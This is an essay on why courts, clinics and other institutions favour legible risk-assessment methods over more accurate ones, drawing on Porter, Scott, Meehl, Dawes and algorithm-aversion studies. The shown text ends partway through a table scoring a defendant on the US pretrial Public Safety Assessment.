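# Why institutions often choose legible risk assessment methods over more accurate ones

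## What accuracy, legibility and adoption mean

Courts, clinics, intelligence agencies, newsrooms and engineering organisations all have to judge risks, such as how likely a defendant is to miss a hearing, a patient to relapse or a bridge to fail. Most could do this in more than one way. An experienced person can weigh up the case, a formula can combine a few facts using weights taken from past cases, or the institution can average several forecasters' probability estimates. These methods differ in accuracy, and institutions do not always use the most accurate one. One explanation is that they prefer a method that outsiders can follow and check, even if it is somewhat less accurate.

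Company accounts are a small example. Shareholders in American companies receive audited accounts and would like to learn from them whether the company is about to fail. The auditor, who has examined the books, may have a fair idea, but the accounts do not include that opinion. The historian of science Theodore Porter, in *Statistics, Social Science, and the Culture of Objectivity* (1996), thought it could often be very helpful, since perfectly legal accounts can mislead badly. However, auditors find it awkward to announce that a client is nearly bankrupt, a favourable opinion that proves wrong invites lawsuits, and regulators press for standard categories that need no interpretation. Leaders of the American profession argued in the 1920s and 1930s that the public would do better to rely on professional judgement, but they largely lost the argument.

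Choosing standard figures over auditors' opinions is a puzzle only if the opinions would have predicted failures better. Porter doesn't measure this, and it isn't obvious, since auditors depend on their clients for work, which could bias their opinions. To show that an institution chose a more legible method over a more accurate one, we need to know how well each method predicts, how easily outsiders can follow it, and how much the institution uses it.

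### Accuracy

Accuracy means how close a method's predictions come to what happens. To measure it, somebody has to write the predictions down as probabilities, wait, and compare them with the outcomes. For yes-or-no events a common yardstick is the Brier score, which takes its name from the meteorologist Glenn Brier:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (p − o)²

N is the number of cases, p is the probability the method gave to a case, and o is 1 if the bad event happened and 0 if it didn't. The score is the average of the squared differences between p and o, so lower is better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, one who is always certain and always wrong scores 1, and one who always answers 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens.

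Suppose three of ten cases turn out badly. Method A gives all ten a 30% risk. Method B gives the three bad cases and one other a 60% risk, and the remaining six a 10% risk.

| | Method A | Method B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Squared gaps, three bad cases | 3 × 0.49 = 1.47 | 3 × 0.16 = 0.48 |
| Squared gaps, seven good cases | 7 × 0.09 = 0.63 | 0.36 + 6 × 0.01 = 0.42 |
| Total | 2.10 | 0.90 |
| Brier score (total divided by ten) | 0.21 | 0.09 |

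Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match observed frequencies. Events given a 30% probability should happen about 30% of the time. Method A is perfectly calibrated, since it gave all ten cases 30% and three turned out badly. Method B is a little off, because three of its four 60% cases (75%) and none of its 10% cases turned out badly. A method can therefore be perfectly calibrated and still, like method A, be useless for telling one case from another.

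AUC (area under the curve) measures how well a method tells cases apart. It is the chance that the method ranks a randomly chosen bad outcome above a randomly chosen good one, with ties counting as half. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Three bad cases and seven good ones make 21 pairs. Method A ties on all of them and gets 0.5. Method B ranks 18 pairs correctly and ties on three, which comes to 19.5 out of 21, or 0.93. AUC depends only on the ranking, so dividing all of method B's probabilities by ten, to 6% and 1%, would leave its AUC at 0.93. But its Brier score would rise to about 0.27, worse than method A's. A clinic that only wants to know which patients to see first might not mind, but an insurer using those probabilities to set premiums would charge far too little and lose money.

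All of these measures need an agreed outcome, and the easiest outcome to count may be the wrong one. The textbook chapter *When is automated decision making legitimate?* gives the example of police forces that predict arrests because they cannot observe all crime. A method can forecast arrests well and still be a poor guide to crime. The chapter also argues that people may value a decision process for reasons other than accuracy, such as whether it considers all the relevant facts or whether those affected can understand and contest it. An institution that rejects the most accurate method is therefore not necessarily making a mistake.

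### Legibility

The term "legibility" comes from the political scientist James C. Scott, whose book *Seeing Like a State* describes how governments simplify what they govern so that officials can see it. He compared the results to abridged maps, which show only the part of a society that interests the official observer. In an essay for Cato Unbound's online symposium on the book, Scott gave the example of a road between Durham and Guilford, Connecticut. People in Durham call it the Guilford Road, while people in Guilford call it the Durham Road, as do people in several other towns with their own roads to Durham. These names work well for locals, but an ambulance dispatcher needs an unambiguous name, "Route 77".

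Neither name is the more correct one. Each is legible to somebody, and the same goes for methods of judging risk.

Scott was interested in how officials read the public. Carrying the word over to risk assessment turns it round, because now the official's own method is what somebody else wants to read. Legibility in this sense is how easily people outside a method can follow, check and defend it, and it comes in three forms which often part company:

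- *Legible working*: an outsider can see how the inputs led to the answer. A score that a clerk adds up from five items on a form has this.
- *Legible output*: the answer comes in a form the office already uses, such as a category or a short written judgement.
- *Legible record*: somebody logged the past predictions and scored them, so anyone can see how often the method was right.

An experienced doctor's diagnosis has legible output because a colleague can read it and act on it at once. But its working is mostly hidden, and it has no record unless the hospital tracks how often the doctor is right. Written reasons reveal the working only partly. Katherine Strandburg, a legal scholar quoted in *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, argued that institutions demand reasons from people because people are inscrutable, but don't expect an accurate description of how they thought. In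 a prediction market, traders buy and sell contracts that pay out if an event happens. Nobody can say exactly why a contract's price is 34 cents, and an office that deals in written assessments may not know what to do with the number, but anyone can look up how often contracts at that price paid out.

Legibility also depends on the reader, who may be the person using the method, a supervisor, a court or the public. Audited accounts follow published rules, and a regulator can check the accounts line by line, but Porter doubted that many shareholders could read them at all. A method that the public can't understand might still satisfy the supervisor who has to approve it, and the supervisor's understanding may matter most for adoption.

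A simple indicator can become less accurate because an office adopts it. Scott's essay gives the example of a French tax on doors and windows, which an assessor could count from the street and which tracked the size of a house almost perfectly. Peasants then built and altered their houses to have as few openings as possible. An accuracy figure from before adoption may therefore overstate the method's accuracy in use.

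### Distrust and explicit rules

Porter argues in *Trust in Numbers* (1995) that officials give up the freedom to use judgement because outsiders pressure them to. Professionals whom the public trusts can decide by judgement and keep their reasoning to themselves, but those who face suspicion and powerful opponents have to show how they reached their decisions, and explicit numerical rules are a good way to do that. On this account, a profession that relies on strict calculation is often a weak one. For example, Porter suggests that a body of experts deciding what each person ought to pay in income tax might conceivably do a better job than the tax code, but people would soon suspect the experts of abusing their power.

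His main American case is the Army Corps of Engineers, which builds dams, levees and waterways. Early in the century, according to the abstract of his chapter *U.S. Army Engineers and the Rise of Cost-Benefit Analysis*, others usually accepted the Corps's figures on its authority alone, so it had little need for standard methods. A 1936 flood control act then required the Corps to find that a project's benefits exceeded its costs before construction. As projects grew, so did opposition to them. Electricity companies, which disliked public power stations, complained that the Corps ignored how demand varies over the day. Railways, which disliked canals, made the Corps explain how it estimated future freight and what interest rates it assumed. They won few disputes but made it very hard for the Corps to defend its discretion.

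The Army Corps of Engineers and the Bureau of Reclamation both wanted to build the same large dam on the Kings River in California. A presidential directive said that the balance of benefits between flood control and irrigation should decide which agency got it, but the two agencies measured benefits differently and reached different answers. Congress backed the Corps, President Roosevelt backed the Bureau, and the dispute lasted more than a decade. Fights like this one led to uniform rules of calculation, which Porter (2007), in *The Rise of Cost–Benefit Rationality as Solution to a Political Problem*, describes as suited to the constrained politics that created the demand for them. The rules made rival estimates comparable, but finding out whether they also made them more accurate would require comparing the forecast freight and flood damage with what came later.

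British actuaries, who calculate premiums and reserves for life insurers, faced a similar demand in 1853, but the outcome was much better for them. In a speech recorded in UK Parliament's *Assurance Associations*, the politician James Wilson told the House of Commons that promoters had proposed 335 new assurance offices since an Act of 1844. Only 149 had opened, and 90 of those had already stopped trading. The Act made every company file an annual balance sheet, but Wilson believed that no Member of Parliament or actuary could tell a company's true condition from the returns. Parliament appointed a select committee to investigate.

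The experienced actuaries told the committee that no fixed public procedure could tell sound companies from unsound ones. Surfing Complexity's *Book review* (2024) quotes Porter's account of their warning that uniform rules of calculation might yield "uniform errors", and that a sound company depended on judgement and discretion. They offered their own character as a guarantee instead. The Encyclopedia of Actuarial Science's *History of Actuarial Profession* (2004) records that when the committee asked about the accuracy of financial reports, Samuel Ingall answered that the best security was "the character of the parties giving them", and William Farr assured it that "actuaries are gentlemen". This persuaded the committee, whose recommendations closely matched the resolutions of the Institute of Actuaries, the professional body founded five years earlier. The actuaries' own journal noted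 the match with pleasure when it reprinted *The report from the Select Committee on Assurance Associations*.

There was plenty of distrust in London in 1853, so the two cases don't simply show trust in one country and distrust in the other. In London the distrust was directed at the fly-by-night companies, and the established actuaries managed to present themselves as the solution. The Corps' rivals, by contrast, attacked the Corps itself and had experts of their own. Two cases from different centuries can't settle what made the difference, but they do suggest asking whom outsiders suspect and whether the suspects are strong enough to refuse the outsiders' demands.

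A later Act required each company to have an actuary investigate its finances at intervals and to send the Board of Trade an abstract of the report in a prescribed form. Actuaries still made the judgements, but the Spectator welcomed the published results, which for the first time let "an ordinary man" choose an insurer intelligently.

### Adoption

An institution can "use" a method in several senses, so adoption has degrees. A method is *formally in place* when a law, contract or manual provides for it. It is *consulted* when the people who decide look at its result before deciding. It is *able to change decisions* when some of those decisions differ from what they would have been without it.

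The balance sheets of 1844 were formally in place, since the law required them and companies filed them, but if Wilson was right they helped nobody who consulted them. The Corps's benefit-cost ratio looks much more firmly adopted. A project could not lawfully go ahead without a favourable one, and according to the Congressional Research Service's *Discount Rates in the Economic Evaluation of U.S. Army Corps of Engineers*, such analyses are still central to decisions about projects. Even so, the members of Congress who oversaw the Corps wanted projects for their own districts and did not examine the sums very closely, and Surfing Complexity, summarising Porter, describes the numbers as ultimately negotiable. If engineers can keep finding benefits until the ratio passes one, the rule may rarely stop a dam, even though it is law and everyone consults it. Showing the highest degree of adoption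 requires either cases in which deciders followed the method's answer against their own wishes, or a comparison of decisions before and after the method was introduced.

### A hypothesis that could fail

Suppose an institution can choose between two methods of judging the same risk. One is more accurate, and the other is more legible to the people who can hold the institution to account. The hypothesis, which evidence could contradict, is that the institution will adopt the more legible method to a greater degree.

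The clearest evidence against the hypothesis would be an institution that let a more accurate but less legible method change its decisions when a more legible one was available. An institution that left a method unused even though it was both more accurate and more legible would be less direct evidence, because it would show that something other than legibility decided the choice. That might be cost, habit, law or the interests of the people whose judgement the method would replace. The case of the actuaries in 1853 counts against the simpler claim that legible methods always win, because the profession persuaded Parliament not to ask for uniform rules. It doesn't test the fuller hypothesis, because nobody compared the accuracy of the actuaries' judgement with that of a rule.

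Some cases are not evidence either way about whether institutions choose legibility over accuracy. If two methods are almost equally accurate, or researchers still disagree about which is more accurate, choosing the more legible one does not show that an institution preferred legibility to accuracy. The same is true when the institution could not have known which method predicted better, which is common because most offices never record their predictions.

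It is also easy to make the hypothesis fit the outcome after the fact, perhaps without noticing. There are three forms of legibility and at least four kinds of reader, so almost any method that is adopted will be legible to someone in some way. The only way to avoid this error is to use what people demanded at the time to decide which form of legibility mattered, and to whom, before looking at which method was adopted.

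## Statistical formulas and clinical judgement in psychology

Psychology is a good place to begin testing the hypothesis because psychologists have probably compared expert judgement with simple formulas more often than researchers in any other field. The American psychologist Paul Meehl distinguished two kinds of prediction in his book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954). A specialist makes a clinical prediction by weighing up a case informally, while a statistical prediction comes from a rule based on records of past cases. Statistical rules were usually at least as accurate as specialists, and anyone could see how they reached a prediction, but most clinicians continued to work without them.

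### Meehl's question

Meehl distinguished the kind of information from the way it is combined. A psychologist can read a page of test scores and form an impression, or put the same scores into an equation. An equation can also use a nurse's note that a patient is "withdrawn", coded as 1 or 0. Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, complain that critics confused the two and thought Meehl was defending mental tests against interviews. He was asking only whether a specialist or a rule predicts better, given a set of facts about a person and a short list of possible outcomes. Recht (2025), in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, points out that Meehl thought clinicians were indispensable for open-ended questions.

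The earliest comparison Meehl found dates from 1928. The sociologist Ernest Burgess, working with the Illinois parole board, listed 21 facts about each prisoner, such as age, type of offence and work history, and counted how many favoured success on parole. Of the 68 men with at least 16 favourable facts, only one offended again. Of the 25 men with fewer than five, 19 did. Prison psychiatrists judged the same men. According to Recht, one psychiatrist's predictions of failure were right 30% of the time and another's were right 51% of the time, and the count's were also right 51% of the time. The psychiatrists and the count were about equally accurate at predicting success, though Grove and Meehl rate the psychiatrists slightly higher. But the psychiatrists left many cases undecided, while the count produced a prediction for every man.

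In 1943 T. R. Sarbin compared college counsellors' forecasts of first-year grades with an equation that used only an aptitude score and the high-school record. The counsellors had both of these, plus further test scores, an eight-page form about the student's home and habits, and an interview. Their forecasts were about as accurate as the equation's for women and less accurate for men. The gap was much wider in M. P. Wittman's 1941 study of electroshock therapy for schizophrenia, which tested a 30-item scale whose weights Wittman had set by judgement. The scale correctly placed about 81% of the 343 patients in one of five outcome groups, and the psychiatric staff about 45%. The staff also judged the patients' outcomes, which Grove and Meehl think probably made the staff's predictions look more accurate than they were.

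Meehl had collected about 20 comparisons of clinical judgement with statistical formulas by 1954. He judged that the clinicians did better in one of them, but a reviewer found a statistical error in it, and Grove and Meehl count it as a tie. In the others, the statistical method did as well as the clinicians or better.

### What later syntheses found

Grove later led a much larger synthesis, which he and Meehl summarised in 1996 and which appeared in full in 2000 as Grove, Zald and colleagues, in *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*. The team looked for every study published in English since the 1920s that set a human prediction about health or behaviour against a mechanical one, meaning any procedure that always gives the same answer for the same inputs. They found 136 studies containing 617 comparisons, on matters as varied as college grades, jaundice, parole and business failure. For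 each study they took the median difference in accuracy, and they declared a winner only if it came to roughly the gap between 50% and 60% correct. (Recht puts the threshold at five points, half of what Grove and Meehl state.)

Stefanía Ægisdóttir and colleagues (2006) reviewed only predictions by mental health practitioners. They found 67 studies from 56 years of research, and 48 comparisons of clinical and statistical prediction met their strictest criteria. Recht reports the results of those 48.

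| | Grove and colleagues | Ægisdóttir and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Scope | Health and human behaviour | Mental health practitioners' predictions |
| Studies | 136 | 67 |
| Formula clearly better | 64 studies (47%) | 52% of 48 comparisons |
| About equal | 64 studies (47%) | 38% |
| Clinician clearly better | 8 studies (6%) | 10% |
| Average advantage of the formula | About 10% | 13% |

Grove and Meehl had hoped to find areas in which clinicians did better, but the eight studies that favoured clinicians shared no field, type of clinician or other obvious feature. In most of the 136 studies the clinician had more information than the formula used, and the clinician never had less. Clinicians' training and experience made little difference to how well they did.

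Nearly half of the studies were ties, in which an institution that kept its experts would have given up little or no accuracy. Grove and Meehl count ties in the formula's favour because it is cheaper. Meehl once estimated that a case conference at a veterans' hospital cost at least 12 times as much as having a supervised clerk apply a formula. That is a fair argument about money, but it doesn't show that clinicians were less accurate. The studies mostly measured hit rates or correlations, which test how well a method tells cases apart much more than whether its probabilities are calibrated. The evidence also looks less one-sided in medical diagnosis than in psychology. The few studies that have compared diagnostic prediction rules with doctors' judgement have rarely found the rules better. Mostly the two strike a different balance between missed diagnoses and false alarms.

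### Why a formula tends to win

Recht argues that statistical rules win almost by definition once everyone agrees to score predictions on average. Suppose ten prisoners have identical files and three of them will reoffend. Anyone who has only the files has no basis for treating the ten differently. If every prisoner gets the same probability p, the Brier score is

0.3 × (1 − p)² + 0.7 × p²

which is lowest when p is 0.3, where it comes to 0.21. The same holds for any group of people with identical data: the best prediction is the rate at which the event happens in that group. A table of past cases is an estimate of exactly that rate.

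Suppose a clinician reads the same ten files and gives some prisoners 10% and others 50%, depending on mood or on which file came before. The average is still 30%, but if the variation has nothing to do with who reoffends, the expected score rises to 0.25, the same as answering 50% every time. Inconsistency makes a clinician's predictions less accurate even when they are right on average.

This argument covers only methods that use the same information, and it assumes that the future resembles the past. A clinician who knows something that isn't in the file could predict more accurately than the table. In most of the 136 studies the clinicians did know more, but they still tended to be no more accurate. That is an empirical finding about clinicians and doesn't follow from the mathematics.

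In 1970, Lewis Goldberg measured how much inconsistency reduces the accuracy of clinical judgement. He gave 29 clinical psychologists psychiatric patients' scores on a personality questionnaire and asked them to judge whether each patient was neurotic or psychotic. He then fitted an equation to each psychologist's judgements and compared both with the patients' actual diagnoses. For 26 of the 29, the equation was more accurate than the psychologist it imitated. Each equation used only the psychologist's own weights but applied them the same way every time. Grove and Meehl report that 15 studies have reproduced the effect, though it is small.

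A formula that imitates an expert's judgements may work by removing noise, but it gains very little from the particular weights the expert gives each item. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) describes formulas in which the psychologist Robyn Dawes and a colleague gave the items random weights, making sure only that each item counted in the right direction. On average, these formulas did about as well as the imitations. The experts contributed their knowledge of which items to look at and in which direction each one counted. Dawes also cites a study in which doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, coded their features and then rated the overall severity. The overall ratings did not predict how long the patients lived, but a statistical model using the features the same doctors had coded did.

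Weighting is hard partly because the items come in different units. Dawes asks how an admissions officer should compare an applicant who has a test score of 750 and a grade average of 3.3 to one who has 680 and 3.7. To do it well, the officer would need to know how widely scores and grades vary among applicants and how well each predicts success, and most officers don't know this.

Experience may not teach clinicians better weights, because they often don't find out how their predictions turned out, and what they do find out can mislead them. Admissions officers, for example, see how accepted students do after a good programme has helped them, but never see how the rejected students would have done. Even full feedback doesn't seem to solve the problem. In an earlier study, Goldberg told judges immediately after each of 861 trials whether they were right, and they were still far less accurate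 than an equation that gave four variables equal weight.

### Three numbers and equal weights

That last equation is what Dawes calls an improper linear model. A linear model multiplies each item by a weight and adds up the results. In a proper one, the weights are calculated to fit past outcomes as closely as possible, while in an improper one they are set some other way, such as by intuition, at random or by making them all equal.

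Dawes's main example comes from the psychology department at the University of Oregon, where faculty in 1969 rated 111 graduate students on a scale from 1 (dropped out in academic difficulty) to 5 (outstanding). Dawes tried to predict the ratings from three facts in the application file: the score on the Graduate Record Examination (GRE), the undergraduate grade average, and how selective the student's college was. The equal-weights version subtracts the average from each item, divides by the item's standard deviation (a measure of how widely it varies), and adds up the three results.

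Suppose that applicants average 650 on the GRE, 3.5 in grades and 3 on the selectivity scale, with standard deviations of 50, 0.2 and 1. Dawes's two applicants, with a college selectivity invented for each, would come out like this:

| | GRE | Grades | College | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First applicant | 750 → +2.0 | 3.3 → −1.0 | 3 → 0 | +1.0 |
| Second applicant | 680 → +0.6 | 3.7 → +1.0 | 4 → +1.0 | +2.6 |

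The second applicant ranks higher. Adding the raw numbers instead would have put the first applicant ahead, 756.3 to 687.7, because GRE scores are so much larger than the other numbers.

At Oregon this sum had a correlation of 0.48 with the later faculty ratings, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. The admissions committee's own ratings managed 0.19. That last figure is shaky, because the committee's rating scale kept changing and only 23 students had comparable ratings. The comparison also covers only students whom the committee had let in, which tends to lower correlations. But the pattern was similar in other studies that Dawes brought together:

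| Prediction | Judges | Equation imitating the judge | Random weights | Equal weights | Fitted weights, tested on new cases |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neurosis or psychosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Illinois grades, Illinois judges | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Illinois grades, Oregon judges | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Oregon faculty ratings | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

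Equal weights can beat weights fitted to the data, partly because different sets of weights give very similar rankings as long as each weight has the right sign. Take two uncorrelated standardised items, X and Y. The formula X + 2Y gives Y twice the weight of X, and 2X + Y does the reverse, but their results still have a correlation of 0.80. The covariance is 2 + 2 = 4 and each variance is 1 + 4 = 5, which gives 4/5. If X and Y are themselves correlated at 0.5, as test scores and grades might be, the figure rises to 0.93. The equally weighted formula, X + Y, correlates at 0.95 with either of the others when the items are uncorrelated, so using the wrong weights changes the results little.

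The other reason is that fitted weights are estimated from a sample, and in a small sample they partly reflect chance. Dawes's rule of thumb is that fitted weights need 15 or 20 cases per item to beat equal weights on new cases. At Oregon he fitted them on half of the students, or about 18 per item, and equal weights predicted better. In the neurosis study, which had 861 patients and 11 scores, the fitted weights were clearly better. An institution with plenty of records therefore loses some accuracy by rounding the weights off, and Grove's synthesis also found that properly weighted formulas did best.

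None of these correlations is high. A dean who considered the Oregon results told Dawes, "Twice nothing is nothing." Dawes replied that explaining 16% of the variation was better than explaining 4%, and that the dean was assuming somebody could predict the other 84%.

### The objections and the replies

Grove and Meehl answer 17 objections that they had heard from clinicians. One is that statistics describe groups, whereas a clinician treats a unique individual. They ask the reader to imagine a doctor who recommends an operation but won't say how often it succeeds or kills the patient, because this patient is unique. They also imagine a prisoner whom a dictator forces to play Russian roulette once, with a choice of two revolvers, one holding a single round and the other five. The prisoner would be foolish to think the odds don't matter just because there is only one play. They concede that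 a person belongs to many groups at once, each with its own rate, and that no neat rule determines which group to use.

Clinicians object that they often notice relevant facts that a formula leaves out. Meehl gave the example of a professor who, according to an equation, has an 84% chance of going to the cinema on Friday night. If the researcher then learns that the professor has just broken a leg and is in a hip cast, it would be absurd to stick to the equation.

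Grove and Meehl reply with arithmetic. If a clinician agrees with the formula on 80 of 100 yes-or-no cases and overrules it on 20, the two have the same hit rate on the 80, and exactly one of them is right on each of the 20. The clinician is therefore more accurate overall only if most of the overrides are correct. Studies show that clinicians are seldom more accurate, so most of their overrides must be mistakes. A broken leg is a good reason to overrule the formula because nobody disputes the fact or its consequence, whereas people can dispute both whether "this man has an unresolved conflict with his father" is true and what follows from it.

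They then weaken their own argument by noting that many disagreements with the formula come from inconsistency rather than deliberate overrides, and that these could be hiding a smaller number of good overrides. If so, telling clinicians never to depart from the formula might make things worse. They recommend a high threshold for overriding it, and in 1996 they knew of no study that had tested the question.

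Grove and Meehl answer the complaint that formulas treat people as objects by saying that caring about patients means wanting what is best for them. A doctor who chooses penicillin because trials favour it can still be kind at the bedside. Other clinicians said that the studies didn't apply to them personally. Grove and Meehl call this professional narcissism, since only one or two clinicians in a hundred might beat the formula and hardly any had kept a record to show that they were among them. Dawes describes a similar case outside the clinic, in which 43 bank loan officers each used five financial ratios to predict which 30 of 60 firms would go bankrupt. On average they classified 74% of the firms correctly, while a single ratio, assets to liabilities, classified 80% correctly. Only nine officers did better than that ratio. The result is relevant to the auditors' opinions that American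 company accounts leave out, although the loan officers had only the ratios and an auditor would have seen the books.

The objection that formulas go out of date is stronger than Grove and Meehl allow. They answer that a clinician's experience goes out of date too, and that checking a formula takes only a clerk and a couple of years of records. But Recht notes that many organisations don't check, and that medical risk scores can stay unchanged for decades after they stop working well. He also worries that practitioners who keep deferring to a formula will lose the skill to notice when it fails.

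### Trust in a formula before and after it errs

Grove and Meehl, who favoured formulas, wrote in 1996 that most professionals still relied on informal judgement, though they gave no count. They offered informed guesses at the reasons, including fear of losing work. If two of a court's 20 social workers could write its reports on offenders equally well with a formula and a supervisor, the other 18 would have reason to worry. Grove and Meehl also mentioned self-image, attachment to theories and a general dislike of machines that outdo people, but thought poor scientific training was the biggest factor.

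*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) tested people's reactions directly in five experiments with about 2,400 students and online workers. In the main version, participants used application files to forecast how well business students had done. Some first watched a statistical model make 15 forecasts and saw the true results, some made 15 forecasts of their own, some did both and some did neither. Everyone then chose whether to tie a cash bonus to the model's forecasts or their own.

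The model was better in every experiment. In the business-school task, its forecasts correlated 0.53 with the true results, compared with 0.16 for the participants' forecasts. Yet people who had seen the model's forecasts were less likely to choose it. Of those who saw both sets of forecasts, 83% saw the model do better, and even they were generally less likely to bet on it than people who had not seen it perform. (In one of the four experiments that tested this, the difference among those participants was too small to rule out chance.) Seeing the model make errors reduced people's confidence in it, while their own larger errors barely reduced their confidence in themselves. A legible record therefore made these people less willing to use the more accurate method. Dawes had met the same reaction at a veterans' hospital in Michigan, which stopped using Goldberg's formula for telling neurosis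 from psychosis because it made "obvious errors", even though the formula had beaten every clinician who had tried the task.

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found what looks like the opposite. They asked people to estimate a number, such as a stranger's weight from a photograph, then showed them advice and let them revise. For the weight, everyone got the same advice, 163 pounds, but some were told that it came from an algorithm and others that it came from people. Participants moved 45% of the way towards the algorithm's number and 30% of the way towards the people's. When a bonus depended on the forecast they chose, 88% chose a model's forecast over another person's and 66% chose it over their own.

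The two findings fit together fairly well. Logg and colleagues' participants had not seen the algorithm make mistakes, and in Dietvorst's experiments the people who hadn't seen the model perform also tended to favour it or were indifferent. Boston University's *Algorithm Appreciation* reports another suggestion, that people accept algorithms when deciding for others and resist them when deciding for themselves. But that is hard to reconcile with the 66% who trusted the model over themselves with their own money. Opinion may just be mixed. *In Praise of Computation*, published in 2025, found people about equally divided between a human and an algorithm across a range of settings. Many moved towards the algorithm after learning something about it and many did not change their view, which suggests that better training would win over some clinicians but probably not all.

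Professionals may be harder to persuade than the public. Logg and colleagues also tested 70 people who worked in American national security, and they took less advice from any source than the online participants did. This made them less accurate, although the test covered only three forecasts. Professionals may also have a reputation to protect. Dietvorst and colleagues cite several studies in which people often preferred human forecasts, including Eastwood, Snook and Luther (2012), and another in which people judged professionals more harshly for seeking advice from an algorithm than from a person. Someone who might have to explain a bad outcome to a patient or an employer has a reason to avoid the formula, even if they know it is more accurate.

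People seem more willing to use a formula when they keep some control over the decision. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2020), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, report that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts, even slightly. The four universities that Dawes knew to be using an admissions formula similarly screened applicants with it and left the final choice to a committee.

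### Who was asking to see the working

This case is awkward for the hypothesis. The formula was at least as accurate as the clinicians, and its working was far more explicit, yet they resisted it for decades. Their resistance shows that legible working is not enough to get a method adopted. It can't show whether they preferred accuracy or legibility, because the formula did at least as well as they did on both.

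The clinician's answer had other advantages. It came in a form that colleagues and courts were used to, a diagnosis or a recommendation from a qualified person, and people with power over clinicians rarely demanded to see how they had reached it. Porter's account of the Army engineers would predict this, because explicit rules spread there when strong opponents attacked the engineers' discretion. The clinicians' opponents were mostly psychologists who could embarrass them with correlation tables but had no power to stop them.

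Dawes gives two examples of that pressure. In 1970 he proposed that the University of Oregon use a point system to divide cuts in fellowships among its departments. He was told "you can't systemize human judgment". Six months later, the committee realised that it could not defend cutting fellowships by intuition, and it adopted such a system. In Denver in 1974, the police wanted a new type of bullet, which civil liberties and minority groups opposed. The researchers Kenneth Hammond and Leonard Adelman got the policymakers to name their aims, which were stopping an attacker, avoiding serious injury and protecting bystanders. Ballistics experts then rated the bullets on each aim. Nobody could agree on how to weight the aims, so the researchers weighted them equally. The bullet with the highest total was better on every count than the one in use, and the city council and the other parties accepted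 it.

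## Risk scores in American courts

Parole boards and judges face much stronger critics than Oregon's fellowship committee did, including prisoners, higher courts, newspapers and voters. If outside pressure makes officials adopt explicit rules, it should do so here, and to some extent it has. Nearly every American state now has statistical risk scores somewhere in its courts or prisons, but researchers have found surprisingly few decisions that the scores changed.

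### Parole by points

Ernest Burgess's count of favourable facts about prisoners went into use within a few years. In the 1930s Illinois employed actuaries to prepare such predictions for its parole board, but hardly any other state did the same for decades.

The federal government adopted point scores much later. Around 1970, the US Parole Board still gave little or no explanation for its decisions on when to release federal prisoners, and prisoners, judges and members of Congress attacked them as arbitrary. The board asked a team of criminologists to study its past decisions, and they turned the patterns they found into a grid. One side showed the seriousness of the offence, and the other showed the prisoner's prospects on parole, estimated with a short points-based checklist called the "salient factor score". Each cell gave a range of months to serve. Examiners could go outside the range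 but had to explain why in writing. The board tried the grid in one region in 1972 and then extended it across the country, and Congress wrote the guidelines into law in 1976.

The board changed its method only when its critics were strong enough to threaten its discretion, much as the Army Corps of Engineers had done. Accuracy doesn't explain the timing, because the board could have had a better method ten years earlier. Gottfredson and Moriarty, in *Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgments in Criminal Justice Decisions*, cite studies from 1961 and 1962 in which formulas did better than parole boards, in line with the research in psychology. Still, the board did not choose legibility over accuracy, because the point score was both more legible and more accurate.

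The grid protected the board for only about a decade. In 1984 Congress abolished parole for new federal offenders, as part of a wider shift towards punishing people for what they had done instead of what they might do. Risk scores came back mainly as a way to put fewer people in jail. Esthappan (2024), in *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments*, reports that at the turn of the century only 12 American jurisdictions used them before trial. Now 11 states use them statewide, as do 228 counties in other states.

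### How the Public Safety Assessment works

Soon after an arrest, a judge decides whether the defendant will wait for trial at home or in jail, often in a hearing of two to five minutes. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) gives the judge scores for three risks: that the defendant will miss a court date, that the police will arrest the defendant again, and that the new arrest will be for a violent offence. The Laura and John Arnold Foundation, a charity, paid the researchers Marie VanNostrand and Christopher Lowenkamp to create it, and they finished in 2013.

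According to a factsheet from Stanford Law School (2019), the researchers started with 1.5 million cases from nearly 300 jurisdictions and kept about 750,000, leaving out incomplete records and defendants who had stayed in jail. They tested hundreds of factors, including drug use, housing and employment. Information that officials could get only by interviewing the defendant did not improve the predictions, so the researchers kept nine factors based on the current case and the defendant's record and age.

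To find out how much each factor should count, they used logistic regression, which fits an equation of this form to past cases:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

Here p is the probability of the bad outcome, p / (1 − p) is the odds, and each x is 1 if a factor applies and 0 if it doesn't. Raising e to the power b₁ gives the odds ratio, the number by which the first factor multiplies the odds. If the ratio is 2, the factor raises a defendant's risk from 20% (odds of 1 to 4) to 33% (odds of 2 to 4).

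Lowenkamp told the Stanford team that the tool's developers rounded the odds ratios to make scoring easier and help the tool work in more places. Adding the rounded ratios is also a shortcut, because the equation adds their logarithms. Dawes's results suggest that such a shortcut loses little accuracy as long as every factor counts in the right direction.

The points are public. The table applies the rules in Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *Public Safety Assessment* (2020) to an invented defendant. He is 22 and was arrested for shoplifting while awaiting trial on another charge. He has one misdemeanour conviction and missed one court date last year. A dash means the factor doesn't count towards that score.

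| Factor | Defendant | Missed court date | New arrest | New violent arrest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Age at arrest | 22 | – | 2 | – |
| Current offence violent | No | – | – | 0 |
| Another charge pending | Yes | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Misdemeanour and felony convictions (two factors) | One misdemeanour | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Violent convictions | None | – | 0 | 0 |
| Missed court dates, past two years | One | 2 | 1 | – |
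| Missed court dates, earlier | None | 0 | – | – |
| Past sentence to jail or prison | None | – | 0 | – |
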